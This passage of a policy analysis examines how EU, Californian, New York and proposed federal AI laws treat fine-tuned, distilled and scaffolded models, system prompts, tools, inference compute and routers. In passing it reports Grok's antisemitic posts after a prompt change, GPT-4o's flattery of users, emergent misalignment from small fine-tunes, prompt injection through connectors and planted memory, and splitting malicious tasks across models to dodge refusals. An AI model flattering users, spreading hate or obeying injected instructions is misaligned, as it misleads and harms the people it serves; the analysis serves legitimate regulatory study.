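The bill does not define "artificial intelligence model", and that omission matters most here. If a model is a trained network, companies that only build products around one remain subject to state reporting rules. If a model is a machine-based system, Company B builds one whenever it assembles an assistant, and hardly any maker of AI products is solely a deployer. The exception for deployers refers to "AI systems", which the bill also leaves undefined. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the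 related question of whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

Section 9 of the July text has no time limit, so it would displace state laws until Congress changed it. The June draft would have displaced them for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised that provision at a debate in Washington on December 1, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) mistakenly attributes the provision to the FRONTIER Act.

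Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents. Those developers would also have had to publish a child protection plan if they ran popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. Section 9 would block the safety plan and incident reporting requirements but leave the child protection requirement in place. The bill died in Utah's Senate after the White House opposed it, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

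### A federal minimum instead of a boundary

On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed replacing the ban in section 9 of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's report on her new summary of the bill. State laws that protect people more than the federal act does would survive. A court would then have to decide which law is stricter, and would have less need to decide whether a state law regulates models or products, or development or deployment.

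It can also be difficult to tell which law is stricter, because a law may be stricter in one clause and weaker in another. SB 53 gives Company A 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while the July text of the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours. But SB 53 applies once a developer starts training at the required scale, and the federal duty to publish a safety framework would begin at least a year after enactment. If courts compared whole statutes, the federal law might displace SB 53 entirely. If they compared individual duties, Company A might have to follow some duties from each law.

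Trahan had not released the full text of the revision by November 29, so it is unclear whether the definitions of a model and of a substantial modification have changed. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors of S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

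## When a modified model counts as a new model

The FRONTIER Act's term "substantial modification" concerns a developer that changes its own model, but Company B changed Company A's. Its fine-tuning produced a network that Company A never tested, and a law on models has to treat that network either as a version of Company A's model or as a new model made by Company B. The EU decides this mainly by comparing the computation used for the change with that used for the original training. California and New York add the two amounts together.

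### The one-third criterion

No article of the AI Act specifies when a modified model becomes a new one, although Recital 97 mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Under Article 25, a company that modifies an AI system can become its provider, but this applies only to high-risk systems. Recital 109 limits a model provider's duties after a modification to that modification. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a study of EU law on modified models, find two possible meanings in Recital 109. The recital may only reduce the original provider's duties when that provider updates its own model, or it may imply that anyone who fine-tunes a model can become a provider. They prefer the second meaning, partly because the original provider often does not know what others have done to its model.

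The European Commission also takes the second view in its guidelines. A downstream modifier, meaning a company that changes another's model and does not act on its behalf, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission borrowed the idea from the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which an important overhaul can turn an old product into a new one. As an indicator of a significant change, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Company A's model, the threshold is

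2×10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7×10^25 operations.

Suppose Company B's fine-tuning took 10^22 operations. That is 0.005% of the original training, and Company B would need nearly 6,700 times as much to reach the threshold. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, a company in this position remains only the provider of an AI system if its modest fine-tuning does not materially alter the model.

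As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If Company A's network has a trillion parameters and Company B adjusts all of them, 10^22 operations are enough for about 1.7 billion tokens of code, while reaching the threshold would take about 11 trillion. Since the number of parameters is the same in both training runs, the test is effectively whether Company B trained the network on a third as much data as Company A did. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, with a fixed one, a company that fine-tuned a large model would reach the threshold with less data than one that fine-tuned a small model.

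The criterion applies whether a change makes the network safer or more dangerous. Company B would cross the threshold if it used 7×10^25 operations to make the network refuse dangerous requests, just as it would if it used them to make the network better at hacking.

If its modification passed the threshold, Company B would have to document only that modification, and its copyright policy and summary of training content would cover only the data it added. But because Company A's model has systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified model does too. Company B would then have to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce systemic risk. It probably could not confine that assessment to its own modification, since the risk comes from the whole network. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification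 will do. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

### When the original figure is unknown

If Company A keeps its training compute secret, Company B could try to estimate it. Company B has the weights, so it can count the parameters, but it also needs to know roughly how much data Company A used. If Company B cannot be expected to know the compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the threshold for the relevant class of model. The threshold is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

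| Original model | Original training compute | Threshold if known | Threshold if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's model | 2×10^26 | 6.7×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| A general-purpose model without systemic risk | 9×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| A smaller model that the Commission has designated as having systemic risk | 5×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |

The fallback is usually stricter, by a factor of 20 in Company A's case, because it treats the original model as if it had only just qualified for its class. Company B is far below either threshold, but a company planning a much larger modification would have good reason to ask Company A for the model's training compute before signing a licence. The designated model is an exception because its actual compute is below the usual threshold for systemic risk. A modifier that does not know that figure therefore gets a more lenient threshold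 than one that does.

### The original maker's updates, and fine-tuning through an API

If Company A spends another 10^26 operations on reinforcement learning, half as much as its original training, it still has the same model under EU law. The Commission treats all of a provider's work on a model as a single lifecycle, including work a contractor does on the provider's behalf. Company A must keep its documentation up to date and continue to assess systemic risk. If Company B did the same training independently, it would become the provider of a new model.

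The lifecycle rule keeps Company A's duties in force between releases and prevents the company from treating each update as a separate small model. But two versions years apart may behave very differently and still legally be one model, so the rule depends on Company A revising its assessments when the model changes.

Under the rule, it also matters who modified the model, which is unclear when a customer fine-tunes it through an API. The customer uploads examples, the maker's servers run the training, and the customer can then send requests to the adjusted model. In a footnote, the Commission leaves such cases to be assessed individually but suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

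In the running example, Company B has the weights, so it is the modifier. If it had uploaded the same code to Company A's fine-tuning service, Company A would have kept control of the weights and might count as the modifier. The modification, however large, would then be part of the lifecycle of Company A's model, and Company A would have to include it in its continuous assessment of systemic risk. Two networks with identical weights could therefore have different legal positions because of where they were trained. Treating Company A as the modifier seems sensible because it could inspect the uploaded data, test the result and withdraw it. But Company B would have chosen the data and might be the only one that knew their purpose.

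### Adding up the operations in California and New York

SB 53 has no counterpart to the one-third criterion. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the count towards 10^26 operations starts with the original training run and adds any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer later carries out on an earlier foundation model. The amended New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts in the same way. A developer that trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later adds 2×10^25 of reinforcement learning has used

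9×10^25 + 2×10^25 = 1.1×10^26 operations.

The developer now has a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have used enough computing power. When its duties begin depends partly on its plans, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" the required computing power. The developer was therefore a frontier developer from the first day if it planned both stages from the outset, but became one later if it decided on the reinforcement learning only after seeing how the base model performed.

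How this applies to Company B is less clear. The network it fine-tunes was already a frontier model and remains one. But to be a frontier developer, a person must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specifications for such a model.

On a narrow reading, Company B is a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 operations itself. It used 10^22, so it is not one. On a broad reading, the technical specifications include the rule for counting operations. That rule covers both "the original training run" and fine-tuning of "a preceding foundation model", without specifying who carried out the run or made the model. Company B's count would therefore begin with Company A's 2×10^26 operations, and any fine-tuning would make Company B a frontier developer.

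The narrow reading is better. The words "the person has used" would add little if another company's computing counted. The broad reading would also require a transparency report from anyone who substantially modified an openly published frontier model through fine-tuning and supplied the result to others. That conflicts with the legislature's stated wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law also directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates that limit the term "frontier developer" to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". Gluck likewise concludes that neither state's law is meant for small developers.

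SB 53 lacks a clause that California's legislature had included in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, to cover modifiers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, from 2027 SB 1047 would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with more computing power than a threshold set by a state agency.

But the narrow reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and sells the weights to another, which adds 2×10^25. The finished model took 1.1×10^26 operations, but neither company used enough to be a frontier developer. SB 53 combines the revenues of affiliated companies to decide whether a developer is large, but it has no similar rule for their computing power. Two subsidiaries of one group could therefore try to split the training the same way, though a court might well refuse to treat them as separate if they did so to avoid the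 law.

The European Commission's consultation draft had a rule against this kind of splitting. As Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would also have become a provider if its training pushed the combined total past 10^25 operations for the first time. They approved of the rule, but the final guidelines leave it out of the test for modifiers. If a company now adds 2×10^24 operations to a model that took 9×10^24, the total of 1.1×10^25 is enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the modification used less than a third of the original compute, so the one-third criterion does not make the company a provider. Because that criterion is only an indicator, the Commission could still decide that the company had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

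### Distilled models

Distillation weakens the connection between training compute and capability, because a small network can acquire some of a large one's abilities by being trained on its output. If Company A distils its own model, the result counts as the same model under the EU's lifecycle rule. Suppose instead that Company B trains a new eight-billion-parameter network on text generated by Company A's model.

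The European Commission does not count the computation used to train the parent model, so Company A's 2×10^26 operations are not part of the new network's total. It does count the computation used to generate synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, including data that the developer later discards. The rule on synthetic data applies only to the threshold for systemic risk. For the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the network's own parameters.

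The two totals can be far apart. Suppose Company A's model, with its trillion parameters, writes 10 trillion tokens, and Company B trains the small network on the best trillion. The training takes about

6 × (8×10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4.8×10^22 operations.

Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but the parent is much larger and writes ten times as many tokens as Company B keeps:

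2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2×10^25 operations.

The small network is thus below the threshold for a general-purpose model and above the one for systemic risk. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in the Act's sense, so Company B might argue that its network is neither a general-purpose model nor one with systemic risk. The argument would fail if the network could perform a wide range of tasks, because the threshold for a general-purpose model is also only an indicator.

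Company B could also publish the synthetic data. The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public material. Publication would therefore remove the 2×10^25 operations from the count without changing the network's capabilities.

Hacker and Holweg would avoid this accounting by presuming that a network distilled from a model above a threshold inherits the relevant capabilities, unless there is evidence to the contrary. New York's original clause on distilled models took a similar approach. The New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

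That clause would have required a regulator to compare capabilities rather than add up operations, but it did not specify how similar the capabilities had to be. It also applied only if the parent model had itself passed the thresholds for computing power and cost, so it would not have covered a company that distilled an already distilled model.

National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) predicted that the clause would survive, but without it Company B's small network is not a frontier model in either state. The network began with fresh weights, so there is no preceding foundation model whose training a regulator could add to the total. Even if the regulator counted the generation of the synthetic text, the total would be a fifth of the threshold.

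### How much a small fine-tune can change

Small amounts of training can have large effects, which makes a test based on compute less reliable. In Howard's example of Qwen 2, fine-tuning that took about 0.03% of the original training time reversed the model's answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang. The same proportion of Company A's training would be 6×10^22 operations, about a thousandth of the EU's threshold for a new provider.

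Hacker and Holweg point to research on emergent misalignment, in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They conclude that a regulator cannot infer that a modification is minor just because the dataset was small or few parameters changed.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports that the rate at which a model recommended urgent care when giving medical advice fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after fine-tuning. Restoring part of the model's earlier internal activity raised the rate to 22.6%, which suggests that changes in that activity caused much of the drop. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can alter a safety-relevant behaviour. However, the analysis did not examine intermediate versions of the model, so it cannot show how early in fine-tuning the shift began or how little computation is enough to cause it.

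A change like this might also fall outside the wording of the Commission's test. The fine-tuned model may recognise emergencies as well as before but recommend urgent care less often. Its generality would be the same, and arguably its capabilities too, and bad advice from one medical product is unlikely to be a systemic risk. The test covers a model's capabilities more clearly than its tendencies, which may be easier to change with a little training.

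The compute criterion still has advantages. Company B can calculate the number of operations before it begins, and a regulator can check it afterwards. Many companies fine-tune models, mostly for harmless purposes, and few could carry out the evaluations that the Act requires of a company like A. If every fine-tune might create a new model, many of these companies would probably stop fine-tuning or ignore the law. A threshold as high as a third avoids that problem by excluding nearly every modification, including the dangerous ones.

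### Measuring behaviour or classifying changes

Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues would instead measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. A regulator would compare the original and modified models and treat the modified one as new if their behaviour differed enough. The fall in urgent-care recommendations would count towards that difference, however much computation the modification used.

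A test of this kind is harder to apply. Someone has to choose which behaviours to compare and how large a difference matters, and a comparison of programming skills would not reveal a change in medical advice. Company B could not know its legal position until it had trained the network. It would also need the original model. Company B has it, but a company that fine-tunes through an API might not if the older version has been withdrawn. A large measured difference might also be an improvement. The Act's existing definition of a substantial modification, which applies to high-risk systems, has no numerical threshold either. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* therefore treats its figures only as evidence for whoever makes the legal decision.

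Hacker and Holweg propose to classify modifications as insubstantial, substantial or so extensive that they create an entirely new model. They would keep the one-third criterion and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what might go wrong because of the modification. A modification could make the modifier a provider under either test. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually be insubstantial, while fine-tuning on hate speech would be substantial even if it took very little computation. They would also review changes that leave the weights untouched, such as a new system prompt, though these would rarely count as substantial.

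Hacker and Holweg would make a modifier's duties depend on the type of risk the modification changes. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a real person of a crime. The company would have the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider, and would have the stricter duties for systemic risk only if its modification had changed a systemic risk.

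Company B's fine-tuning on ordinary code would probably be insubstantial under this proposal. If the company had instead trained the network on a large collection of working attacks on software, the review should reveal a serious new risk. The weakness is that Company B would be reviewing its own work and would take on more duties if it found a problem. A review based on the training data may also miss emergent misalignment, because the resulting behaviour is unexpected. Testing the modified network would be more likely to detect it. The two proposals would therefore work better together, with the review used to choose which behaviours to test and the test results used to check the review's conclusions.

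Koen Holtman and Ze Shen Chin, who work on AI standards, object that some modified models end up unregulated. Under the Commission's rules, this can happen to Company B's fine-tuned network. The lifecycle of Company A's model covers only work that Company A does or that others do on its behalf, so it does not include Company B's network. Company B used far less than a third of the original compute, so it does not count as the provider of a new model either. The modified network therefore has no model provider of its own.

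Hacker and Holweg use a case with the same structure to argue that fine-tuners must sometimes count as providers. A company takes a model with systemic risk, fine-tunes it on hate speech, and offers the result as a chatbot. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, and the original provider did not do the fine-tuning, so nobody has to evaluate the changed model for systemic risk unless the company becomes a model provider. Under the one-third criterion, it becomes one only if the fine-tuning was very large, although the Commission could depart from the criterion in a case like this one.

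The Commission could answer that Company A must assess its model's systemic risks in advance, including those from what others can foreseeably do with it. The Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of modifications above a third, which suggests that it expects Company A to foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is reasonable for common changes, such as fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals, but much less so for emergent misalignment. Company A can run trial fine-tunes before it releases the weights, but it cannot test the network that Company B will later make from them, and the Act's rules on models do not require Company B to test it.

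## Risks that appear after training: prompts, tools and run-time computing

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a regulator can compare the new network with the original. But Company B could leave Company A's network unchanged and still rewrite the system prompt, connect new tools, give the assistant a memory, let it work longer on each task or combine it with other models. Because none of this is training, the network's training compute stays at 2×10^26 operations, and Company B comes no closer to the EU's one-third criterion.

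Few other legal triggers depend on such changes. In the EU, Company B takes on the heavy duties for systems only if the assistant is given a sensitive use. In California, Company A has the duty to publish a transparency report, and nothing Company B does to its own product triggers that duty.

### The system prompt and the Grok incident

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic comments, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts, took the chatbot offline for a time and updated its public system prompts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Turkey banned Grok for insulting its president.

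xAI apologised on July 12 through Grok's own account. In the statement, which afaqs' *Elon Musk's Grok AI apologises for its horrific behaviour* (2025) quotes, the company traced the behaviour to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". It added that this was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". The update had been active for 16 hours, as Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown* reports, and had made the bot susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* gives the mechanism: an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt, and it led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X.

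xAI therefore placed the cause in the surrounding code and not in the model. This is the company's own account, and xAI had reason to prefer it, since a bad instruction is much quicker to remove than a bad habit in the weights. There was also an earlier change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had told Grok in its public instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a fact-check that PolitiFact published two days before xAI's statement, pointed to that instruction and judged that Grok's training had probably played a role too.

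The two explanations are compatible. An instruction to match the tone of a post can produce praise of Hitler only if the network can write such praise and does not refuse. xAI's statement plausibly explains what changed that week, but it does not show that another model would have behaved the same way under the same prompt.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied yet in July 2025, but a similar episode would trigger few duties under either even now. Offensive posts fit none of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. In the EU, hateful content on a large platform falls mainly under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services.

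OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that system prompts are easy to change but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than further training. In the spring of 2025, the company withdrew a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much and adjusted the system prompt of the version it kept. It then trained the next generation, GPT-5, against flattery, and in early measurements on live traffic the behaviour was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This is good evidence that training is the better way to instil a habit, though Grok's 16 hours of misbehaviour suggest that a prompt can be enough to undo one.

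### Tools, permissions and memory

Tools let the model's text have effects outside the chat window, but they also give attackers a way in. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had two outside groups attack ChatGPT for two weeks through its connectors, which link the chatbot to services such as a user's email. The groups reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed its safeguards and handling of connectors before the release. These were weaknesses of the product, and OpenAI tested the model alone for prompt injection separately. One of OpenAI's defences is entirely outside the model's weights. Once ChatGPT has called a connector, it can open only stored copies of web pages, so a hijacked model cannot send private data to a live site.

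Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, likewise want providers to limit an agent's permissions outside the generative model. This makes sense because an attacker who can prompt a model to take an action can probably also prompt it to ignore a rule against that action. They advise providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, every system it connects to and every person it affects. For a coding agent like Company B's, they find that the main relevant EU laws are the AI Act, for its transparency rules, and the Cyber Resilience Act. The latter sets security requirements for products with digital elements, so it matters if the agent's code ends up in such a product.

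A new tool can also count towards an EU finding of systemic risk under Annex XIII, and under the FRONTIER Act a new feature could require Company A to file a new report. Otherwise, the law mostly does not cover permissions, so Company B could let its assistant change live databases without telling anyone.

Memory and retrieval change the assistant more gradually. If it stores notes on each customer's code and reads them later, its hundredth session may go very differently from its first, although the weights are the same. A false note, or a document an attacker has planted in the store, can distort its output for months.

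The AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) might apply. It covers a change to a high-risk system that the provider did not foresee in its first assessment and that affects whether the system complies. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, objects that the definition treats modifications as separate events, whereas an agent with a memory adapts continuously. Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Company B's assistant is not high-risk, so its drift triggers none of these rules.

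### The same model in different scaffolding

Several evaluators have held a model fixed and changed the software around it. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) used long tasks, mostly in software. The figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and in a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), come from *SWE-bench Verified* and *SWE-bench Pro*, which consist of real programming problems.

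| Model | Tasks | Scaffolding compared | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, Level 2 | Best and worst of three designs | 28 points | Starace |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA, Level 2 | The same three designs | 6 points | Starace |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Standard scaffold (45.9%), Claude Code (55.4%) | 9.5 points | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
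| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands (77.6%), the vendor's set-up (80.9%) | 3.3 points | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's tasks | ReAct, Claude Code | Not significant | METR |
| GPT-5 | METR's tasks | Triframe, Codex | Not significant | METR |

Starace's simplest design was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first, and one added a step that rated its progress. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on scaffolding, but Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from planning on the harder questions. The 28-point gap needs some caution because it excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct version also had a web browser, while the other two had a search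 tool, so the tools may explain part of the gap.

METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. It measured the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat Triframe only 14.5% of the time. METR found this unsurprising, because programmers mostly use the commercial products interactively and its tests have no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help.

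Opus 4.5 gained almost ten points from Claude Code on one set of programming tasks but showed no measurable gain on another. The most likely explanation is that a poor or unsuitable scaffold prevents a model from using much of its ability, while the choice between two good scaffolds makes little difference.

The larger comparisons fit this reading. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyzed the public SWE-bench leaderboard and found that scores for the same model differed by a median of 15.6 points between scaffolds, while scores for the same scaffold differed by a median of 12.0 points between models. In a statistical fit, scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and model effects 47.9. Both ranges are rough, despite the nearly perfect fit, because it estimates 16 numbers from only 20 averaged scores. The survey, by contrast, attributes only two to four points to scaffolding for recent Claude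 and Gemini models. Replacing the model inside the SWE-agent scaffold made a far larger difference, raising the score from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

A regulator who wants to compare models faces a further problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 sets of agent tasks and asked how far a ranking would survive a change in the conditions. On their scale, 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, and rankings of the underlying models between 0.15 and 0.84. In simplified notation, they calculate the reliability of a model ranking as

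M ÷ (M + S/s + T/t + E/(s×t)).

M is the variance in scores from lasting differences between models. S is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better, T is the same for tasks, and E is what remains. The lowercase letters are the numbers of scaffolds and tasks. Adding tasks shrinks the last two terms but does not change S/s. If S is as large as M and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds. In the actual data, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1. A score for "Company A's model" from a single scaffold is therefore mostly a score for that model and scaffold together.

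All of these results concern ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports about 60,000 tests of safe behaviour on six models, each questioned directly and through three scaffolds. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. Scaffolding explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, and the average results for two of the three scaffolds were within two points of those for direct questioning. This is the best support so far for testing the safety of a model on its own.

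The third design, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may be a measurement artefact, because splitting the questions removed the multiple-choice answers from most of the pieces, and question format alone changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. The average also combines opposite effects, since on the flattery questions Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this design and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration. None of the four test sets measured catastrophic risks, so the small average effect may not carry over to them.

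### More computing per answer

A model that works through a problem in text usually does better if it can write more, check its work and try again. Whoever runs the model sets the limit on how much it can write, normally as a number of tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger inference budgets than published tests usually allow. Each model ran in the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task when it was told whether its answers were right, and five when it was not. The gains below are averages over the six models.

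| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
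| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. A run also earned full credit if any of its submissions was correct, which overstates how useful the models are in practice, because a real user may not know which answer to trust. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small partly because the starting budget was already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two programming benchmarks rose by about 25% when AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a better example of a real limit, since all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

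Models get better at hacking when they can use more tokens at run time. AISI estimates that the strongest models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier study, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so steady gains require exponentially more tokens. Even so, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's tests.

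Training compute does not register any of this. At two operations per parameter for each token, an attempt with 50 million tokens takes Company A's trillion-parameter network roughly

2 × 10^12 × (5×10^7) = 10^20 operations,

or one two-millionth of the training run. Any customer who can pay for that much computing can lengthen the hacking tasks the network completes, perhaps severalfold, and no threshold in the EU or the United States moves.

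The EU deals with the problem indirectly, by keeping the duty on the model but asking Company A to test it inside plausible systems. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models and "not AI systems", but Company A must still consider the architecture of the systems, the other software and the "computing resources available at inference" (when the model runs), as far as it can reasonably foresee them. Company A must also test its model with methods that match both the model's expected use and the means of likely attackers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists test-time computing, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning among the things a developer may have to adapt.

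California has no comparable list, but its law covers a developer's internal use of its own AI, which a focus on products would miss. Company A can run its own network with more computing than any customer would pay for, long before it sells anything. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a large developer has to address the catastrophic risk from such internal use in its published framework.

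### A product with a router

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a product made up of several models. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, reasoned at length before answering. A router chose between them for each message, based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and what the user asked for. After users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions took over. Developers who paid for the API could use the thinking model without the router.

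gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main differed in safety as well as ability. When testers used known tricks to get help with non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. On the hard version of HealthBench, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% and gpt-5-main 25.5%. So the safety of an answer could depend on which model the router picked, and sometimes on how many messages the user had already sent.

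OpenAI also kept training the router after release, using signals such as when users switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. A router is a trained component, and changing it can alter the product's behaviour while every language model behind it stays the same. The law does not fit routers well. Training a router adds nothing to the compute of the models it selects. In the EU, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking would be one model if they came from the same pre-training run and separate models if they did not, but neither classification covers how the router chooses between them. In California, it is doubtful whether a router is part of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering routers, because a new routing rule could be a significant change in how the developer deploys a model.

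OpenAI said at the time that it planned to combine these abilities in a single model. The choice between a quick answer and a slow one would then be made within the model's weights, so a law on models would cover it, even though the user would see no difference.

The most capable setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, was the same network as gpt-5-thinking, run with more computing spent on parallel lines of work. OpenAI repeated its biological safety tests in this setting but not its general ones, for which it considered the gpt-5-thinking results a strong proxy. As a precaution, it had classified gpt-5-thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its own category for models that might help a novice cause severe harm. The network was close to that threshold, and extra computing might have pushed it over. OpenAI applied the category whether or not the model ran in parallel, which avoids giving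 the same weights two classifications.

### Several models working together

Company B might also divide the work among several agents, with one to plan, others to write code and another to check it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, agents that worked independently did 70.0% worse than one agent. Independent agents also amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the work.

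Adding agents can therefore make a product more or less capable, and either change can raise its risk. An attacker can do more with a better team of agents, but a team that works badly is more likely to wreck a customer's files by accident. Company A cannot detect either effect by testing only its network.

Nugteren cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, an older open model, together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for each model alone. The experiment comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt. Their adversary gives the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a task to the stronger model and the plainly malicious parts to the weaker one, which refuses less often. The maker of the stronger model may see nothing suspicious in its logs. Nugteren describes the result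 as a failure that emerged solely from interaction, which understates the role of the person who divided the task.

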